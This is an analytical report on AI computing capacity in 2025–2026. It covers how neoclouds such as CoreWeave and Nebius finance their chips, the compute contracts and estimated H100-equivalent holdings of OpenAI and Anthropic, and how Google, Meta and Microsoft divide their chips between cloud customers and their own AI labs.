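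Rentals between cloud companies can also cause chips to be counted twice. Microsoft and OpenAI almost certainly provided 65% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first quarter of 2026. If they used the same share of its computing power, about 0.65 million of its roughly 1 million H100e could also appear in their totals.

Reuters reported in June 2025 that even Google would rent capacity from CoreWeave and resell it to OpenAI. A neocloud with chips already running can sometimes provide capacity sooner than Google can.

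Epoch AI's ownership totals avoid these overlaps because they credit each chip only to its buyer.

### How neoclouds pay for their chips

Neoclouds buy far more hardware than their earnings could pay for. CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion in cash on equipment in the third quarter of 2026, while its operations brought in $2 billion. It covers the gap by signing customers first, then borrowing against the contracts.

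CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts, reached $132.5 billion at the end of September, up from $55.6 billion a year earlier. Much of this comes from a few large customers. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* lists contracts with Meta and OpenAI, the latter worth $6.5 billion.

In a typical loan of this kind, CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary that borrows money, buys the servers and collects the customer's payments. If the subsidiary can't repay, the lenders have first claim on the servers and the contract. They care more about whether the customer will keep paying than about CoreWeave's own finances.

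This makes borrowing cheaper. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on a new loan tied to customer contracts, about half what its ordinary bonds yielded. Some had recently yielded more than 16%, and CoreWeave said that at such rates it would issue no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027.

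CoreWeave still carries much of the risk itself. Lenders have a claim on the company, as well as on the assets they financed, for $41.6 billion of its $46.9 billion debt. Its interest bill in the third quarter was $846 million, more than twice its adjusted operating income. One analyst Dina quotes called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business".

Customers now pay a growing share of the money in advance. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, more than $3 billion of it for data centers already running. In the third quarter, CoreWeave's operations would have used slightly more cash than they produced without advance payments.

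Nebius depends on prepayments even more. The Energy Mag reports that about 70% of its new deals in the second quarter of 2026 included upfront payments, which covered an estimated 50% to 60% of the related capex. Nebius says that in the next quarter, prepayments on new deals that met its criteria covered more than 100% of that capex. The company expects $17–20 billion of prepayments in 2027, against planned capex of $40–45 billion.

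A customer that pays for servers before they arrive takes on some of a lender's risk, because it may lose both its money and the capacity it ordered if the neocloud fails to deliver. Accepting that risk makes sense when computing power is scarce, but neoclouds may find it harder to get such terms if supply catches up with demand.

### Nvidia's investments and the concern about circular financing

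Nvidia has helped neoclouds by investing in them and buying their capacity, as well as by selling them chips. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares in January 2026. Under a September 2025 agreement, initially worth $6.3 billion, it must also buy capacity through April 2032 that CoreWeave can't sell to others. This gives lenders some assurance that CoreWeave will keep earning money from its GPUs if a customer leaves. Nvidia also rents GPUs from Lambda, which gives Lambda a reliable customer.

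CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, expects most of the company's capital for 2027 to come from customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*).

Critics call such deals circular financing. When Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud and the neocloud spends it on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia's revenue grows by $2 billion before any outside customer has paid for computing. The neocloud can also borrow against this investment, so its purchases may be much larger than the investment itself. If demand for AI then fell, Nvidia could lose sales, see its shares in the neocloud drop in value and have to pay for capacity nobody wanted, all at once.

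Defenders can point out that Nvidia's $2 billion is only about 5% of the $37–39 billion CoreWeave plans to invest in 2026, and that the $6.3 billion guarantee is less than 5% of CoreWeave's backlog. Customer demand also looks real. CoreWeave said its older GPUs, including Hoppers, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second, which is hard to explain if Nvidia's money had created a surplus.

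That is a good answer to the claim that Nvidia is paying for its own sales, at least at CoreWeave, but a weaker one to the worry about a chain of failures. Some of the largest customers are AI developers that rely on investors to cover their losses, and Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI. Rising rental prices show that these developers want more compute now, but not that they can keep paying for it until 2031.

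The chips exist regardless of who financed them, so circular deals don't inflate the GPU counts. If a borrower defaulted, lenders could take ownership of the servers and sell them or hire another company to run them.

### How much of Nvidia's other growth comes from neoclouds

Nvidia's revenue from customers other than hyperscalers rose by 136% to $47.5 billion between the quarters ending in January and October 2026, while its revenue from hyperscalers rose by 42%. These figures use Nvidia's revised categories, so the buyer that is probably SpaceX counts as a hyperscaler in both quarters.

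Most of the difference arose in a single quarter. In the three months to April, other customers' purchases rose by 60% and hyperscalers' by 2%. Under Nvidia's original categories, the increases were 31% and 12%, a much smaller gap in the same direction. By the October quarter, hyperscalers' purchases were again growing slightly faster than other customers'.

CoreWeave and Nebius can account for a large part of the growth in Nvidia's revenue from customers other than hyperscalers, but probably less than half. Together they invested about $21.8 billion in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that went to Nvidia products, they spent $14.5 billion, or about 30% of Nvidia's revenue from these customers in its October quarter. That revenue had grown by $31.4 billion in a year, so even if the two neoclouds had bought nothing a year earlier, they would account for only 46% of the growth. Some of the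 rest must come from smaller neoclouds, government-backed projects and companies that buy GPUs for their own use.

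## How much compute have OpenAI and Anthropic contracted, and how much do they have?

OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Both have contracted for many times as much. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. Microsoft, the next largest buyer, has $70.9 billion in contracts. These totals include the full value of contracts that set only a maximum, so the two developers may pay much less.

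### OpenAI's commitments in 2025

The table gives the terms that OpenAI and its partners announced.

| Partner | Date in 2025 | Size | Chips | Period | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (SoftBank, Oracle and others) | January | $500 billion, 10 gigawatts | mainly Nvidia | four years | Plan |
| CoreWeave | March to September | $22.4 billion | Nvidia | several years | Three contracts |
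| Oracle, for Stargate sites | July | up to 4.5 gigawatts, over $300 billion | mainly Nvidia | about five years | Contract |
| Nvidia | September | at least 10 gigawatts | Nvidia, starting with Vera Rubin | first gigawatt in late 2026 | Letter of intent |
| AMD | October | 6 gigawatts | AMD, starting with the MI450 | first gigawatt in late 2026 | Contract, in stages |
| Broadcom | October | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI's own design | late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Term sheet |
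| Microsoft | October | $250 billion | not given | not given | Contract |
| Amazon | November | $38 billion | Nvidia | seven years | Contract |

A letter of intent or a term sheet sets out what two companies hope to agree on, and usually doesn't oblige either to buy or deliver anything. Even the contracts may be less firm than they look, because OpenAI and its suppliers haven't disclosed the cancellation terms for most of them.

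In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. AIStockWire's total a year later is about half that. Much of the difference probably comes from the deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which the companies announced in gigawatts without a price.

### What happened to OpenAI's deals

By September 2026, Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with about 0.76 million H100e, and it is still building larger sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will have 5.1 million H100e in the last quarter of 2028, about three times what OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

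SoftBank's role has grown. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that OpenAI had leased a 10-gigawatt campus, as large as the whole original Stargate plan, from SoftBank's SB Energy. The campus is probably the Ohio project that Hsiao (2026) described two months earlier in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*.

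Nvidia offered in a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, paying in stages as each gigawatt of capacity opened. In February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion instead, as part of a larger funding round.

Amazon's contract with OpenAI grew the most. In the same month, the companies added $100 billion to the original $38 billion. AIStockWire's figures include this increase, since Amazon has $248 billion in contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic, and subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI. Microsoft's contract is still listed at its original $250 billion.

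CoreWeave's contracts started slowly. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's revenue from OpenAI was about $1.6 billion at an annual rate. OpenAI's $22.4 billion in contracts would average about $4.5 billion a year if spread evenly over five years, so OpenAI was using only about a third of the capacity it had contracted.

OpenAI's deal with AMD has begun to produce orders for specific capacity. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that TensorWave, a neocloud specializing in AMD chips, would supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of MI455X accelerators over six years. That is less than 8% of the 6 gigawatts in the AMD deal, and it may or may not count toward that total.

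OpenAI could still change its data center plans for 2027. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026), the company discussed revising its expected capacity after the US elections in November, when several candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won.

### OpenAI's first chip

OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno, is designed for running models. OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, which began shipping it in the quarter that ended on August 2, 2026, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said Jalapeno could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU and outperformed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell. Tan was promoting his own company's product, and he was comparing the chips on OpenAI's workloads, which Jalapeno was built for.

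Only about an eighth of the 10 gigawatts that OpenAI and Broadcom announced was under contract by mid-2026. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Broadcom CEO Hock Tan described a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027. He later said he expected OpenAI to deploy more than 5 gigawatts of its Jalapeno chip and the chip's successor. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports that the successor is nearly ready for manufacturing and that OpenAI is working on ideas for a third generation.

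If Jalapeno chips provide as much peak computing power per watt as Blackwell, 1.3 gigawatts of them would add about 1.6 million H100e, almost as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### Anthropic's commitments in 2025

Anthropic announced fewer large deals than OpenAI in 2025.

| Partner | Date in 2025 | Size | Chips | Period | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October | up to one million TPUs, well over 1 gigawatt | TPU | running in 2026 | Contract with a maximum |
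| Amazon (Project Rainier) | October | over one million chips | Trainium2 | by the end of 2025 | Expected use |
| Fluidstack | November | $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York | not given | opening through 2026 | Investment plan |
| Microsoft and Nvidia | November | $30 billion, and up to 1 gigawatt | Nvidia | not given | $30 billion committed |

Amazon seems to have delivered roughly what it promised Anthropic, if its Mississippi campus was for Anthropic as well as its Indiana one. The two campuses had about one million Trainium2s at the end of 2025.

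Anthropic greatly expanded its compute contracts in 2026, and its stock market prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), made many of the terms public. The table takes its figures for the three clouds from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and other terms from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment in late 2026 | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
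|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | After a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | to April 2036 | After a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | to May 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | $125–150 billion, estimated | delivery in 2028–2031 | Not given; payments depend on delivery and deployment |

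The Microsoft minimum is about 50% higher than the original $30 billion, which *Anthropic IPO Preview* dates to November 18, 2025. The Google minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the first version of the prospectus and an amendment. The Amazon commitment comes from an April 2026 agreement for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

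Anthropic has also added suppliers. Forkast reports a deal for 2 gigawatts of AMD's MI450s, with AMD investing up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site from TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner. TeraWulf will deliver the capacity in 2027 and 2028.

### Anthropic's TPU purchases

Patel and colleagues reported that Broadcom would sell 400,000 of the original one million TPUs directly to Anthropic, in finished racks worth about $10 billion. Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 through Google's cloud. A second order, of $11 billion, brought Anthropic's direct purchases from Broadcom to $21 billion.

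The number of chips in those orders is uncertain. At the first order's price of $25,000 per chip, $21 billion would buy 840,000 TPUs. Epoch AI estimates 600,000 for 2026, based on Broadcom's plan to deliver 1 gigawatt. The two figures are consistent if the second order had a higher price per chip or if Broadcom delivers part of it after 2026. Tan also told analysts in June 2026 that Broadcom was selling chips without racks, so Broadcom may no longer receive $21 billion.

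In September, Broadcom still planned to deliver the full gigawatt in 2026, then another 5 gigawatts in 2027 and possibly 10 more in 2028. Tan expected Anthropic to overtake Google as Broadcom's largest customer for custom accelerators in 2027. If computing power per watt stays at the level implied by the 2026 order, 5 gigawatts would provide about 7 million H100e, more than Google's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

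Tan also warned that customers might not be able to install chips as fast as Broadcom ships them. Memory shortages and late data center buildings could cause delays.

### Anthropic's rental from SpaceX

Anthropic's deals with SpaceX grew from a maximum of about $45 billion in May 2026 to $120.5 billion in October. The first deal was for $1.25 billion a month, and Particle.news' *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX $1.25 Billion Monthly for Colossus Compute* puts its size at about 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

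At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, $3.1 billion would rent about 940,000 H100e, if Google's GPUs are Blackwells. If Anthropic's first $1.25 billion a month paid only for Colossus 1, Anthropic's price per H100e was higher, and $3.1 billion would rent about 680,000 H100e at that price.

Anthropic doesn't have to pay most of the $120.5 billion. Neither company can cancel the agreements until January and March 2027, after which either can end them on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic left as early as possible, it would pay at most about $22 billion from December onward. Anthropic could also lose the chips at short notice if SpaceX found a better use for them.

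### Why the gigawatts can't simply be added

Chip suppliers and data center companies announce their deals separately, so several announcements can cover the same capacity. For example, the 400,000 TPUs in Anthropic's first order from Broadcom are included in both Google's "up to one million TPUs" and Broadcom's orders. At 600,000 chips per gigawatt, they need about 0.67 gigawatts. Patel and colleagues reported that Fluidstack would install them in data centers belonging to TeraWulf and another bitcoin miner, Cipher Mining, which have made their own announcements. Adding up the capacity announced by Google, Broadcom and the data center companies would count these chips three times, as 2 gigawatts instead of 0.67.

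OpenAI's deals have the same problem. The Nvidia deal covered 10 gigawatts of chips, while Stargate covered 10 gigawatts of whole sites, most of which would use Nvidia chips. Adding the two figures would give 20 gigawatts even if every Nvidia chip went to a Stargate site.

The figures also cover different periods. Amazon's "up to 5 gigawatts" for Anthropic is part of a ten-year agreement, while Broadcom plans to deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs in 2027 alone. The figure for a single agreement can change. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists about 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Google and Broadcom, but two months later Tan described it as 5 gigawatts.

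Deals are hard to compare even in dollars, because they include different things. For example, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* that OpenAI's Camellia project is supposed to have 3.2 gigawatts and cost $20 billion. Blackwells for just 1 gigawatt of IT power would cost about $24 billion, so the $20 billion can't include most of the chips.

Published totals for Anthropic therefore vary widely. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives one of the lower totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds $417 billion of commitments to the $125–150 billion for later TPUs. Anthropic's own total was $900.9 billion by November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That total includes leases and agreements signed after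 September, and some of the payments run until 2045.

Suppliers' filings are only a partial check. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding it Up* (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 business relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't name Akamai.

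### What OpenAI had at the end of 2025

OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI keeps its chips for several years and that the chips it adds each year match what Nvidia was selling shortly before.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated compute | H100e per megawatt added that year |
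|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 103,000 H100e | about 515 for the whole fleet |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 386,000 H100e | about 710 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1,743,000 H100e | about 1,040 |

The last column rises as the chips improve. In 2023 the fleet still had many A100s. Nearly all the chips added in 2024 were Hoppers, and those added in 2025 were a mix of Hoppers and Blackwells. OpenAI's electrical power roughly tripled each year, while its computing power roughly quadrupled.

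For the end of 2025, the calculation is:

- Disclosed power: 1,900 megawatts
- Median after allowing for rounding and other errors: about 1,950 megawatts
- Average for OpenAI's mix of chips: about 890 H100e per megawatt
- Total: 1,950 × 890 = about 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The lower end accounts for the possibility that OpenAI reported the power of whole facilities instead of IT power.

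OpenAI's spending gives a similar result. The company reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at the end of 2025, divided it by rental prices and got 1.64 million H100e. The same method gives about 506,000 for the end of 2024, almost a third more than the power method, but the intervals overlap. The power estimate is more reliable, because annual spending doesn't show how much compute a fast-growing company had on a particular day.

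### What Anthropic had at the end of 2025

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor, OpenAI had a reason to understate the figure, and it may not have known the true one, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI assumes that 52% of this power went to Trainium2s, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to TPUs and Nvidia chips, at 977:

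1,377 megawatts × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) = about 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. The estimate is less sensitive to the assumed share of Trainium2s than to the power figure. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Amazon's Indiana and Mississippi campuses suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium2s, which is consistent with the estimate of about 540,000 from the calculation above. Anthropic also rented many TPUs and Nvidia chips, so a total above one million H100e is plausible.

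Spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. Anthropic reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI, although it had 68% as much computing power according to the estimates. Both figures can be right if Anthropic paid about 40% less per H100e. That's possible, because Trainiums and TPUs are much cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Anthropic may also have received much of its capacity late in the year and paid for it for only a few months.

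22V Research (2026) estimated from Anthropic's deals that the company had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which is higher than the memo's figure. At the average efficiency in Epoch AI's model, that would be about 1.7 million H100e, the top of Epoch's interval. But 22V acknowledges that its timing may be imprecise.

### How much they have added in 2026

OpenAI probably had at least 2.2 million H100e by September 2026. Abilene alone had grown by about 0.5 million since December, and OpenAI had little reason to give up older capacity while it was still expanding. The true figure could be much higher. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. At constant prices, that would triple its computing power to about 5 million H100e, but rental prices have risen, so the money may buy less.

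Anthropic could have 3.6 to 3.9 million H100e by the end of 2026, if its largest known deliveries arrive on time:

| Source | H100e |
|---|---|
| Compute at the end of 2025 | 1.19 million |
| Growth at New Carlisle through October | 0.35 million |
| SpaceX capacity expected by December | 0.7–0.95 million |
| 1 gigawatt of TPUs from Broadcom | 1.4 million |

This rough total assumes that all the new chips are running by December, which is unlikely for TPUs that Broadcom ships late in the year. It also leaves out any growth in what Anthropic rents from Google, Microsoft and smaller clouds. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be closer in computing power than they were a year ago, but the evidence doesn't show which has more.

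Anthropic's spending on compute has grown quickly. Forlini reports that compute cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute alone in the third quarter. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts.

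### From renting to owning

Neither company owned much hardware at the end of 2025. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). That would have bought only about 24,000 H100e, even if all of it had gone to GB200s. By the end of June, Anthropic had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started.

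Anthropic now wants more control over its hardware. In a program called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the land, power and buildings, and specialist companies manage the sites. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it also buys some equipment directly and wants to depend less on cloud companies. The Fluidstack plan, which covered New York and Texas, seems to have been an early version of this program. Augment lists both states, along with Louisiana and Indiana, among the reported locations for Anthropic's leased TPUs.

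Much of this hardware won't belong to Anthropic, though. Investors set up a separate company to pay for the first gigawatt of TPUs. It borrowed about $35 billion, bought the chips and leased them to Anthropic. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt, so lenders rely mostly on Broadcom, which has a much longer financial record than Anthropic. Anthropic controls the chips, but a count of its purchases wouldn't include them.

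OpenAI has designed its own chip, but it may not own the copies that run in data centers. Broadcom is working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, and OpenAI's chips could end up in a leasing company too. Hsiao describes OpenAI as moving from building its own data centers to renting them.

Tan expects both developers to run their own data centers eventually, as hyperscalers do. He has an interest in that outcome, because it would let Broadcom sell to them directly instead of through Google or another cloud company.

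### Paying for it depends on growth

Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total, even if it uses less capacity than it ordered. It pays only as they deliver the capacity. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion under its compute contracts in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Payments then average about $117 billion a year through 2030. Anthropic probably can't make these payments unless its revenue keeps growing, but it could make them with much slower growth than the twelvefold increase in the year to the third quarter.

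Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will get from it. The company would lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little, and could be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said Anthropic plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts.

Suppliers are covering part of the gap. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

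Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic up to $35 billion more. Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in stages as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google's $20 billion depends partly on revenue targets, and Google can defer payments if Anthropic misses them.

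## How do the owners divide their chips between their own AI work and other uses?

Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had about 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than a third of what Google owned. It estimates that Meta's lab had about 1.0 million, somewhat less than half of Meta's fleet, and warns that both figures are especially uncertain.

Hyperscalers use their accelerators in three main ways. They rent them to customers, including rival AI developers. They give them to their own AI labs for research, training and running models. They use them in existing products, such as the systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see. Oracle mostly rents its chips out, while Meta had no cloud business in 2025 and used its chips for its own AI lab and existing products. Epoch AI can't tell which of the three uses takes the most computing power overall.

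### Google Cloud's half

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi said she expected "just over half" of Google's machine-learning compute to go to Google Cloud in 2026. She had expected about half for 2025. She didn't specify whether these were shares of computing power, electricity or money.

Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment* reports that Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said half of the company's capex was going to Cloud. If the split refers to spending, Cloud probably gets less than half of the computing power, because it has most of Google's Nvidia chips, which cost far more per H100e than TPUs.

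Google Cloud's half is shared between outside customers and Google's own Gemini models, which Cloud runs for businesses that pay to use them. The other half covers DeepMind's research and training, the Gemini app, AI answers in Search, advertising, YouTube and smaller projects. SemiAnalysis' *anthropic growth and bedrock mix* notes that Google Cloud's accounts don't include DeepMind's training costs, which fits this division.

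### The estimate for Google DeepMind

Epoch AI counts all computing power used to run DeepMind's models as DeepMind's, whichever part of Google sells them. Its calculation has five inputs.

| Input | Median | 90% interval | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power Google owned | 4.98 million H100e | 4.25–5.85 million | Estimates of chip sales |
| Share already running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed deployment lag |
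| Cloud's share of running compute | 50% | 45–55% | Google's statements |
| DeepMind's share of Cloud's half | 35% | 20–61% | Epoch AI's judgement |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Epoch AI's judgement |

With the medians, the calculation is:

- Running compute: 4.98 million × 0.69 = about 3.4 million H100e
- DeepMind's share: 0.50 × 0.35 + 0.50 × 0.57 = 46%
- DeepMind's compute: 3.4 million × 0.46 = about 1.6 million H100e

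The 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.6 million. Google disclosed only the 50% for Cloud, and the last two inputs involve a lot of guesswork.

Epoch AI begins its argument for the 35% by comparing Google with its competitors. Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and probably used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers. Google is therefore unlikely to have needed more than 1 million H100e for its business customers, while Google Cloud's half came to roughly 1.6–2 million.

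Google's Nvidia chips are another reason to think the share was below half. They make up about a quarter of Google's computing power and mainly serve cloud customers. If they all count toward Cloud's half, they fill about 50% of it, which leaves at most the other 50% for Gemini. Any TPUs that Google was renting to Anthropic would lower that limit.

The 57% figure for the other half relies partly on a line in Alphabet's accounts called "Alphabet-level activities", which is mostly shared AI research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion on it in 2025, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. About $8 billion of OpenAI's spending went to compute, or roughly 900,000 H100e. If DeepMind used as much compute for research, that research alone would take up just over half of Google's running compute outside Cloud. But the comparison is weak evidence, because Alphabet's figure also includes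 salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and DeepMind pays much less for its compute than OpenAI does.

SemiAnalysis estimated a larger share for DeepMind, with about 40% of all Google's compute going to its training. That would be 80% of the half outside Cloud, leaving a fifth of that half for Search, advertising, YouTube and the Gemini app. A fifth seems too little, because Google's advertising business is about as large as Meta's, which uses a great deal of AI compute.

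At the end of 2025, Google owned almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used. But DeepMind's estimated compute was slightly below OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents, and the uncertainty intervals overlap so much that either lab could have had more.

### How Google allocates scarce chips

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that when he allocates capacity, he starts with what DeepMind needs to train frontier models, then considers long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He added that Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand.

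DeepMind's priority for chips doesn't extend to all of its researchers. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports that Andrew Dai left the company because he didn't expect to get enough compute for a project on understanding images. Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months. Before Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023, its researchers bought chip time with credits, at prices that varied with demand. They sometimes pooled their credits or used those of colleagues on vacation. Now researchers who want more compute often choose short projects that could improve the next Gemini. Most of the people The Star quotes have left to start or join other companies. Google says it has a rigorous process for balancing the needs of current customers against long-term research.

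Kan, Brookhart and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think Google Cloud has won the contest for Google's chips. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (2026), they estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic. Google has also agreed to rent hundreds of thousands more to Anthropic and Meta. Kan and colleagues gave Google almost no chance of catching up with the best models again, a forecast that looked much too pessimistic after Google released Gemini 4 in October.

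Google's TPU rentals affect how it divides its fleet, but its direct sales don't. Ashkenazi says Google uses mostly TPUs internally and can move them wherever it needs them (Alphabet, 2026). But Google can't easily move TPUs back to DeepMind once it has rented them out on a long contract.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). That doesn't show that Cloud's share of Google's chips has grown, because the revenue includes ordinary cloud services and Google's fleet has also been growing quickly.

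### Meta's lab and its recommendation systems

Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's frontier models and does basic AI research, competes for chips with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. These systems now use transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and Meta trains some of them on thousands of GPUs. The systems support an advertising business worth over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that Meta credits better recommendations with much of a 30% increase in the time people spent watching videos on Instagram.

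Epoch AI estimates the lab's compute at the end of 2025 as follows:

- Computing power Meta owned: 2.31 million H100e
- Running, at 74%: about 1.72 million
- The lab's share, at 52%: about 0.89 million
- Compute rented from cloud companies: about 0.09 million
- Total: about 1.0 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.6 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the lab's share of running compute, which could be from 33% to 81%.

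Meta hasn't published the split, according to Epoch AI. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 said 50–60% of Meta's GPUs went to recommendation systems, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Meta's AI lab got about half of the compute Meta added in 2025. The lab's share of the whole fleet may be smaller, because SemiAnalysis estimates that it had very little of Meta's compute in 2024. If it had none at the end of that year, half of the 2025 additions would give it about a third of the fleet, the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the lab's share.

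Evidence suggests the lab already had more than that. Meta said its cluster of over 100,000 H100s was for training frontier models. That cluster alone made up about 15% of the computing power Meta owned at the end of 2024, or about a fifth of what was running. In 2025 Meta gave AI researchers very large pay packages, which would make little sense if it didn't also give them chips, and Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

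In early 2025, Meta said it expected most of that year's capex to support its core business. This seems to point the other way, but it is weak evidence about the split because the core business category includes spending unrelated to AI as well as recommendations. If 70% of capex went to AI and 51% to the core business, the core business share could consist of 30% non-AI spending and 21% recommendation systems. That 21% is 30% of the AI spending, so the lab could have received the other 70% without contradicting Meta's statement.

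### Microsoft's order of priority

On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said the company allocates new GPUs first to meet growing use of its AI assistants, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, and then to its researchers and product developers. The remainder goes to Azure, its cloud business.

The share left for Azure may still be the largest. Hood also said that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract for most of their useful life, and that contracts with some of its largest customers covered their entire useful life. Microsoft can't move those chips to Copilot when demand rises.

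Hood said Azure's growth would have been over 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025, compared with the 39% it reported for the last quarter. Because she gave no upper limit, we can't use this figure to calculate how many GPUs went elsewhere.

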